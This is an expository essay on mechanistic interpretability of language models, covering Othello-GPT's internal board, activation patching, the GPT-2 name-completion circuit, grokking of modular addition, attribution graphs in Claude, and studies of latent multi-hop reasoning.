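Li and colleagues used their method to find which discs mattered for a given prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how the probability of the move changed. For the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. This is good evidence that the model uses the board in roughly the way the rules require.

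### Does an internal board amount to a spark of intelligence?

Grzankowski thinks Othello-GPT does represent the problem, if Li and colleagues are right, and he puts special weight on their interventions. He contrasts it with GPT-2 Small, in which researchers found a circuit (a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour) that completes the story about John and Mary by picking the unrepeated name. He does not go as far as calling Othello-GPT an intelligent player. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also use Othello-GPT to argue that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

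A critic could object that a climate model has internal representations too. It contains numbers that stand for sea temperatures, and its forecasts change if someone alters them, but nobody supposes that it is thinking about the sea. Grzankowski could reply that programmers decided what those numbers stand for, whereas Othello-GPT's representation of the board emerged in training. This is a real difference, but a neural network trained on weather records might also develop an internal representation of sea temperature, and most people would not call that network intelligent either. The objection does seem to show that representing a problem is not the same as reasoning about it. It is weaker against Grzankowski's more modest claim that using representations because of their meaning is a beginning of intelligence.

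The board-like geometry of the representations, which Grzankowski also mentions, is weak evidence. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for all the squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie close together. But a jumbled version of the grid also appeared when they probed an untrained network, so some of the structure did not come from training. The interventions are much better evidence and do not depend on the geometry.

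But the model does not seem to rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes got the whole board right and the earliest at which the model's top predictions were all legal. If the model works out legal moves from the board, the board should appear at the earlier layer. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when the researchers required the probes to get only 90 per cent of the board right, or only the squares that make the legal moves playable.

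Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so a shortcut based on a square's neighbours might often work. Yet changing a disc in the model's internal representation of the board after move 30 still produced the expected predictions, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without the intervention. The model probably uses both this representation and shortcuts, much as Claude used two routes to "Austin".

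Jennifer Lin and colleagues raised a further challenge in 2024, when they concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each work in some situations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes one of the 2024 findings, an artificial neuron that fires after a move that traps the opponent's discs and updates the model's internal board to flip them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe such neurons. A neuron's rule might be that a certain square has just been played, the next square is yours and the one after that is mine.

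A model can use many local rules and still represent the board, because the rules are partly how it works the board out. An eight-layer network could not replay a 50-move game one move at a time, so it has to compute much of the position in parallel. On Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, the rules count against the claim that Othello-GPT has grasped a compact principle, but not against the claim that it tracks the state of the board. They do make gaps in the model more likely.

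### Testing whether the internal world is coherent

Researchers often call Othello-GPT's internal board a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a common working definition of the term: an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy, because a stored list of moves would be enough to reconstruct the board.

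Keyon Vafa and colleagues use a stricter test. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the same next moves are legal, so a model that relies on the board should treat the two lists alike. According to Cao and colleagues, an Othello model trained on championship games fails this test, since it predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. It also produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. Vafa's team found a similar problem in models trained on directions from New York taxi journeys. The models usually gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that do not exist.

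The model trained on random Othello games did not have the same trouble recognising identical positions. Cao and colleagues take the championship result to mean that a model can predict legal moves and have a board state that probes can read while relying mostly on memorised patterns. The warning is fair, but Li and colleagues had already found that their championship model was weaker. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best non-linear probes misclassified about 9.4 per cent of squares. The researchers had only about 140,000 championship games, in which good players avoid most legal moves, so the incoherence may come from limited and selective data. Language models have far more data, but people also choose what to write, so selective data could easily cause the same problem in language models.

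Tracking the position is also different from knowing the rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates the board and a constraint on which moves are legal, and treats the state of the board as something else a model might represent. Cao and colleagues looked for the rules by studying three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move legal only for the opponent. The model trained on random games gave illegal moves little probability overall, though the total rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li's error rate was much lower because it counted only the model's top prediction.

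Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of violation apart, even though the model had seen only legal games in training. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, from how far the activations moved at each step:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The steps tended to be shorter after an illegal move than in legal games. A measure based on this change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best of several methods for breaking the activations into features raised this to about 75 per cent. These results are modest, and without an intervention it is unclear whether the model uses anything the measure detects.

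*MetaOthello* makes the test harder by training models on games with different rules, so the same moves can lead to different boards. This is a useful control because the moves alone do not determine the position, and a probe also needs information from the activations about which rules apply.

### How far the finding extends

A board representation does not require a large model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including the larger LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, which could be matched without labelled examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

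According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), researchers have found much the same in chess, where editing the model's internal board also changes the moves it predicts. The paper extends the approach to poker, where players cannot see the whole state of the game. These results make it hard to argue that learning to predict sequences can never lead a model to represent the situation that produced them. However, ordinary text describes many more things at once than a list of Othello moves does, and a language model can often predict the next word without working out the whole situation.

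Other researchers have therefore probed models trained on ordinary text. Garg compared several of their published results for Meta's Llama 2 models with what a simple classifier could learn from the wording alone:

| What the probe reads | Score from wording alone | Score of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 |
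| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age group of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The location scores measure how much of the variation the probe explains, and the other scores are the proportion of correct answers. The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about where it is, but the world map result is still well supported. The New York result is not well supported, because names that contain boroughs or street numbers could account for nearly all of it. The conversations used for the age probe were also a poor test, since language models had written them to make the imaginary user's age apparent.

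The truth result is the most impressive of the four. Within the number comparisons, wording alone gives a score of 0.99, so a high probe score there would mean little. But wording cues learned from the comparisons don't help judge translations, and the probe still works on translations. It has apparently found something common to true statements on very different subjects, though that might be what the model accepts for the sake of a task rather than what it believes. Garg's comparison also does not test whether Llama 2 uses the information, so these findings still need to be tested with interventions like those on Othello-GPT.

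## Working out which algorithm the model runs

Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, but this doesn't show how the model gets from the board to a legal move. Similarly, a model that adds 35 and 46 could represent both numbers and combine them in any of several ways. To find out which algorithm a model runs, researchers have to identify the parts of the network that contribute to an answer and work out what each part does.

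### Copying an activation from one run to another

The usual starting point is activation patching. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain it with two prompts about capital cities:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and saves all the activations.
2. She runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin".
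3. She runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the one she saved from the France run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. She measures how far the answer has moved from "Berlin" towards "Paris".

For the last step, let $D$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Berlin". The patch restores this share of the difference between the two runs:

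$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Germany}}}{D_{\text{France}} - D_{\text{Germany}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Germany prompt and 2 after the patch, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the difference between the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every head and layer, and those with large effects are candidates for the circuit.

The choice of prompts limits what she can find. Both prompts ask for a capital, so copying an activation that carries only that information doesn't change the output. To find where the model represents which property the prompt asks for, she would need a pair that differs in that property, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

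### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Patching shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a stricter standard. The researcher writes down an algorithm, including its intermediate variables, and says which of the network's activations correspond to each variable. She then changes a variable's value in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change to the network's activations. The network implements the algorithm if its output always changes as the algorithm's does.

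Suppose a model adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. A researcher thinks it first computes $S = x + y$, holds $S$ in certain activations at layer 5, and then adds $z$. For 2 + 3 + 4, $S$ is 5 and the answer is 9. For 1 + 7 + 5, $S$ is 8 and the answer is 13. If she replaces $S$ in the first sum with $S$ from the second, the algorithm gives 8 + 4 = 12.

She now copies the layer 5 activations from the second run into the first. If the model answers 12, her hypothesis has passed one test. If it still answers 9, the model apparently does not use those activations, even if a probe can read $S$ from them. If it answers 13, the activations probably already hold the final answer. If it answers 14, they may hold $y + z$, because 2 + 12 = 14.

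One match could be luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs and report how often the outputs agree. Different circuits can provably pass the same tests, so even perfect agreement would not show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

### A circuit that fills in a name

Grzankowski's example of a disappointing discovery inside a model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object because she receives the drink. The researchers made their prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

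Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent on this task. It may have used a stricter measure, such as requiring "Mary" to score higher than every other word, not just "John".

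Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. They used a version of patching that changes only the direct connections between one head and another, or between a head and the output. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They found three main kinds of head:

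- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") work at the last word, "to". They pick up the signal about "John" and make the next group of heads attend to him less.
- Name-mover heads also work at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name into the prediction.

Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left.

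The researchers also checked what individual heads did. When they simulated each of the three name-mover heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. When they patched the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", as expected.

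The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Two of the heads lower the score of the correct name, for reasons that remain unclear. Eight are backups. The researchers discovered them when they disabled all the name movers and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5 per cent.

To test the circuit, the researchers disabled all the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages from the three-name sentences. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness score was 87 per cent. A good score is less impressive than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap.

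Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it is, disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have about the same effect. This was true for randomly chosen heads, but when they searched for the heads that would produce the largest difference, the two results differed by up to 3.09. Other parts of the model can apparently perform much of the circuit's function. The model also could not do the task when the researchers disabled every feed-forward layer except the first, so these layers matter too, but their role is unknown.

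### Is Grzankowski's verdict on the circuit fair?

Grzankowski accepts that GPT-2 Small may be good at noticing repeated words, but he does not count picking the unrepeated name as competence. He would have liked to find a representation of the sentence's grammar, for instance, and concludes that the researchers found "a dumb process".

One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments supports him. They inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the part where John gives away the milk. The model then rated "John" a likelier recipient than "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the original prompts. It is hard to imagine a competent reader making this mistake. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

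But the same experiment shows that the model does more than count names. Both names now appear twice, so the three-step algorithm would leave no name to output. Yet the model still preferred "Mary" about 77 per cent of the time. It may have used the grammar or a cruder cue, such as the order of the names.

The experiments were also unlikely to reveal much about grammar. The comparison sentences had the same structure as the originals, so patching didn't change any information about that structure. In every standard prompt, the giver was also the repeated name, so the model could choose the right name by counting repeats. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it expects a name at all after "gave a drink to".

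There is evidence that some language models use grammar in other tasks. Millière and Buckner describe work by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT, an older language model from Google. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not "man". The researchers found where BERT's activations recorded whether a word was inside a clause like "that the man holds". When they reversed this information, the model's choice of verb changed as grammar predicts.

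Grzankowski's verdict therefore seems fair for the circuit but premature for the model as a whole. A better test would use a sentence where counting names and understanding the sentence lead to different answers, such as "Mary was thirsty, so Mary's friend John gave a drink to". Discarding the repeated name leaves "John", while anyone who understands giving would say "Mary".

### How a tiny transformer learned to add on a loop

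The second case is the tiny transformer that Beckmann and Queloz use as their main example of grasping a principle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The model trained repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

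The model memorised those pairs long before it could add new ones. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

The model had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. Adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by another, and a turn that goes past the top simply carries on round, so no step has to subtract 113. To add $a$ and $b$ on a loop of $p$ numbers, the model gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

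$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of times the $p$ numbers go round the circle. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the correct answer.

On a loop of seven numbers, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps round to 2. With $k = 1$, the score for $c = 2$ is $\cos(2\pi \times 7/7) = 1$, and the score for $c = 3$ is $\cos(2\pi \times 6/7) \approx 0.62$. The right answer wins, but not by much. Adding the scores for a second circle, with $k = 2$, makes the margin much larger:

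| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers and $k = 1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so one such circle would hardly separate them from it. The model used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

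It can compute the scores without ever working out $a + b$ as an ordinary number. If $w = 2\pi k/p$, the embeddings supply the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine them using rules from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The final matrix combines these two results with the cosine and sine of $wc$ to get the score for each $c$.

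The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the model's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with the values that simple trigonometric formulas predicted, the model's accuracy did not change. Removing the five key values of $k$ from the output reduced performance to chance, and keeping only those five improved it slightly. This evidence comes much closer to the standard of causal abstraction than the evidence for the circuit in GPT-2 Small.

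Once they knew the method, the researchers could look for it in earlier versions of the model. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five circles for the training pairs but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A tester who saw only the model's answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

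### Do other models learn the same method?

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model that learned modular arithmetic from pictures also used repeating features and trigonometric rules. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing a network's design or training settings can lead it to learn a different circuit, so a result about one trained model may not apply to another, even if both get every sum right.

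*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that models do modular multiplication by a simple method, turning it into addition. The method shows up when researchers analyse the model with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication. Earlier work used a tool suited to addition, which, according to the paper, made multiplication look much messier, as if models used every possible $k$ at once.

On a loop of seven, where we subtract sevens until the result is less than seven, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. To multiply 5 by 4, we add the exponents to get $3^9$. Since $3^6$ is 1 on the loop, $3^9$ is the same as $3^3 = 27$, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 on the loop. The multiplication models apparently do something similar, so a computation that looks messy may have a simple description that nobody has found yet.

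Grokking also happens with tasks that are closer to reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers to combine two facts, as in the Dallas example. The models memorised first and generalised much later, though sooner when the training data contained more combined facts for each basic one. According to later work cited in the paper, ordinary text often contains too few combined facts, but adding artificial ones can help. Language models may therefore learn a general method for some subjects while still relying on memory for others.

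### Sums in full language models

Ordinary addition does not wrap round, and language models learn it from text along with everything else. Two teams have given seemingly conflicting accounts of how the models add. Both studied medium-sized open models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and used activation patching to find the parts of the models that mattered for addition.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They found many individual neurons that responded to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the highest total score.

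Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that the models' activations for successive whole numbers form a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argued that the models add by combining positions on the helix, much as the tiny transformer combines angles.

These accounts may be more similar than they sound. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the same score to all numbers with the same last digit, so it acts like a rule about last digits. A circle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even. Beckmann and Queloz cite both papers as evidence that models combine such rules, and also describe separate mechanisms that estimate the size of the answer. For 47 + 38, one mechanism might narrow the answer to numbers ending in 5 and another to the eighties, which leaves 85. Anthropic's researchers found a similar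 mixture when Claude added 36 and 59.

The two accounts still make different predictions. If a model relies on many separate rules, disabling the neurons for one range of numbers should cause errors in that range but not in others. If it relies on circles, disturbing the circle that repeats every 10 numbers should affect the last digit of sums of every size. As in the multiplication case, Nikankin's heuristics could be a simple scheme seen one neuron at a time. Although a helix fits the activations well, the model may not use a single procedure for every sum.

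Other evidence makes a purely general method seem unlikely. Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the weights a model uses for many kinds of input from those it needs only in particular cases. Beckmann and Queloz report that removing the specialised weights made models much worse at reciting memorised text but largely preserved logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues found that removing them also damaged arithmetic. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models treated operations as if the order of the numbers did not matter, which works for 7 + 2 but not for 7 − 2. Those models did well on problems with a fixed layout and failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

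### Telling a heuristic from a general algorithm

A heuristic usually works for only some inputs, so it helps to check how many of the task's inputs a method covers. The circle method covers all 12,769 pairs. Discarding the repeated name works for any two names unless both are repeated. But full coverage doesn't rule out heuristics, because a large collection of narrow rules could together cover every input.

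Testing a model on inputs outside the range of its training data is more informative. Somebody who knows how to carry digits can add 30-digit numbers as well as 3-digit ones, apart from slips, whereas a collection of rules for particular ranges should fail outside those ranges. This test is of little use for the tiny transformer, which can add pairs that were not in its training data but has no way to take in a number above 112 and would need more training to add on a loop of 114.

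A general algorithm should also be compact, with a description much shorter than a list of the answers. Five circles and a few trigonometric rules replace thousands of stored sums. Beckmann and Queloz report that networks typically become simpler when they grok, on several measures of complexity. But how compact an algorithm looks depends on how it is described, as the work on multiplication showed. A short formula is therefore stronger evidence of an algorithm than a long list of rules is of heuristics.

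People would not pass all these tests cleanly either. Children memorise small sums and then learn to add in columns, a compact method that works for numbers of any length. Adults also round numbers, estimate, and check whether an answer should be odd or even. The quick answer "85" might come from a similar mixture of methods in people and models, but nobody can examine a person's neurons as closely as a model's to check.

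Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference between people and language models is that people can notice that a shortcut is unreliable and override it. They describe a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms can overwhelm this circuit when the premises sound implausible. People make the same kind of mistake, as the experiments on believable conclusions showed, but they can often correct it when they stop to think.

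The comparison also has to give the model and the person the same resources. Most people cannot add two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but they can on paper, which shows that they know the general method. A single forward pass is more like mental arithmetic. To compare a model with a person working on paper, researchers would have to let the model write out its steps and then check that it uses them.

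## Tracing several steps of inference inside a large model

GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, so researchers could find its name-completing circuit by patching heads and following the connections backwards. Commercial models are much larger, and people ask them questions that seem to take several steps to answer. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that does not require researchers to guess those steps in advance. For one prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the answer.

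An intermediate result such as "Texas" counts as a step only if it forms inside the model and the answer depends on it. The evidence of reasoning is stronger if the model can also reuse the result in other tasks. Someone who has worked out that a city is in Texas can use this to name the state's capital, neighbours or nickname.

### How to make an attribution graph

Individual neurons are a poor starting point because each one usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. The training penalises the transcoder for using many of its units at once, so only a few of these units, called features, are active on any token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million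 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, so if the passages are all about Texas, they label it "Texas".

The researchers then make a graph for one prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its activations and attention weights.
2. They replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, keep the attention weights at their recorded values, and add an error term wherever the copy differs from the original.
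3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly matter, and group similar features by hand.

Fixing the attention weights makes the contributions easy to calculate. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If the Texas feature's total input is 2.5, Dallas supplied 80 per cent of it. The graph cannot explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another, because the method takes that as given.

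The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in the original model. They rely most on the effect on the output, because their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases can therefore show that Claude performs a certain kind of step, but not how often.

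### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Dallas features activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates a group of features the researchers labelled "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities in general. This group and the Texas features together raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

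When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude output other state capitals. When they turned down the "say a capital" features instead, Claude's output was not a capital. The model therefore seems to compute the place and the kind of answer separately.

To replace Texas with California, the researchers first made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. They found the California features that played the same role as the Texas features and transferred them to the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they tried places that are not American states, they sometimes had to strengthen the new features before the answer changed. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into this part of the computation.

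This is good evidence that Claude forms an intermediate result and uses it. The step from a state to its capital also works for other states, so it is more general than a stored link between Dallas and Austin. But the Texas features do not simply represent the state, since one of them responds to text about Texas law and government. The swaps changed the state but not the question, so they do not show whether the same features could help Claude answer a different question about Texas.

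### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to write most of the line and choose a rhyming word only at the end, as a model that predicts one word at a time could do.

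Turning down the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with "habit". It also changed earlier words, because the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. The researchers then added planning features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

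The model represents the intended ending early, and this representation affects the words before the ending and also works in other poems. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a next-word predictor never looks further ahead than the next word. But the model plans only a single word, about one line in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although the transcoder may have missed some.

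### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One group of features estimates the sum by treating the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another group deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

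These are heuristics, and someone could reasonably say that Claude does not add the way children learn to at school. However, the model reuses the last-digit feature in other contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict the minute at which a measurement period ended.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. The citation contains no explicit addition problem, so the model must have some way of detecting when addition would help.

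The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. For $(4 + 5) \times 3$, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also feed the computation that produces 27. Other features signal that there is more to calculate. So a rule that covers only last digits can be part of a flexible computation.

Some features work across languages too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms found using an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement was imperfect, because they had to make the new features six times as strong as in the original prompt.

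### Two-step questions without shortcuts

To find out how common such steps are, researchers need many questions that weren't chosen because their graphs were interesting. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. The researchers call him the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. They found substantial evidence that models identified the bridge entity, but only moderate evidence that they then used it.

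A model may also reach a correct answer through a shortcut. One prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, but a model could say "United States" just because that country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that models could answer by guessing.

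They then considered only cases where a model could recall each fact separately, and measured how often it combined them without writing anything first. The best models succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge was a country, but about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. The models did much better when they could write out the steps.

The gap between countries and years is strong evidence that the models don't have a fully general procedure for combining facts. But some failures probably happen before the second step, because the model never forms a representation of the bridge. Yang and colleagues found that models formed this representation more often on the kinds of question they did well on.

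Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. Redwood Research tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly this way, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

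A two-step question requires the model to combine facts once, and a three-step question requires it twice. If Gemini had an independent 60 per cent chance of success each time, it would get 36 per cent of the three-step questions right, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation predicts about 10 per cent for Opus 4. This comparison is rough because the questions vary so much, but the models do not seem to lose the ability to combine facts after two steps.

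Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A person who had memorised two invented facts could usually combine them with little trouble.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this problem in small transformers, where they could control everything the model learned. They invented a set of entities and relations and taught an eight-layer model every single fact. They also trained it on two-step questions, but built these from only some of the facts. The model had therefore practised combining some facts and had seen the others only on their own. Its success on new two-step questions depended almost entirely on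 the second fact:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Eventually perfect |
| Seen only on its own | Practised in combinations | Improved later in training |
| Practised in combinations | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge entity had become readable by layer 5. They then tested whether the model represented it consistently. In the Dallas example, this would mean replacing the "Texas" the model derived from Dallas with the "Texas" it derived from another city, and checking whether it still answered "Austin". Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model usually still answered correctly, because the first step had come to produce the same result whichever fact it started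 from. The model began to answer new questions at around the same time.

The model has trouble with the next step, finding the capital of Texas. When it learns that the capital is Austin, the word "Texas" is in the input, so the lower layers can find "Austin" and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-step question, "Texas" does not appear until layer 5, after the layers that could look up its capital have run. The later layers have not learned to look it up unless the model was trained on that fact in combination with others.

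For single facts, Zhang and colleagues could use a linear formula to predict the final activation almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. This fits the idea that the upper layers do little more than convert an answer that is already present. The formula worked less well for two-step questions, where those layers have to combine information.

The explanation also suggests two remedies. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and passed each input through the model twice. On the second pass, "Texas" could go through layers that stored its capital, and the model learned to answer all four kinds of question. Training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, using internal representations instead of words, also helped a lot. Both results are good evidence for the explanation, though sharing weights could help in other ways too.

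Writing out the steps also solves this problem, because once a model has written "Texas", the word enters at the first layer on the next pass. Full language models have many more layers than Zhang's model and may store a fact at several depths, so the mismatch does not necessarily stop them. But Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models also fail some two-step questions because the second step comes too late.

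### Patterns made of arbitrary words

Some reasoning doesn't depend on stored facts. Suppose a prompt contains "mo ki mo", "ta ru ta" and then "bo le". The next syllable should be "bo", because the pattern is ABA, where A and B can stand for anything.

In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind such answers in open language models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. They found three kinds of attention head, which work one after another:

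- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent each word by its role in the pattern, such as A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that currently has that role and output it.

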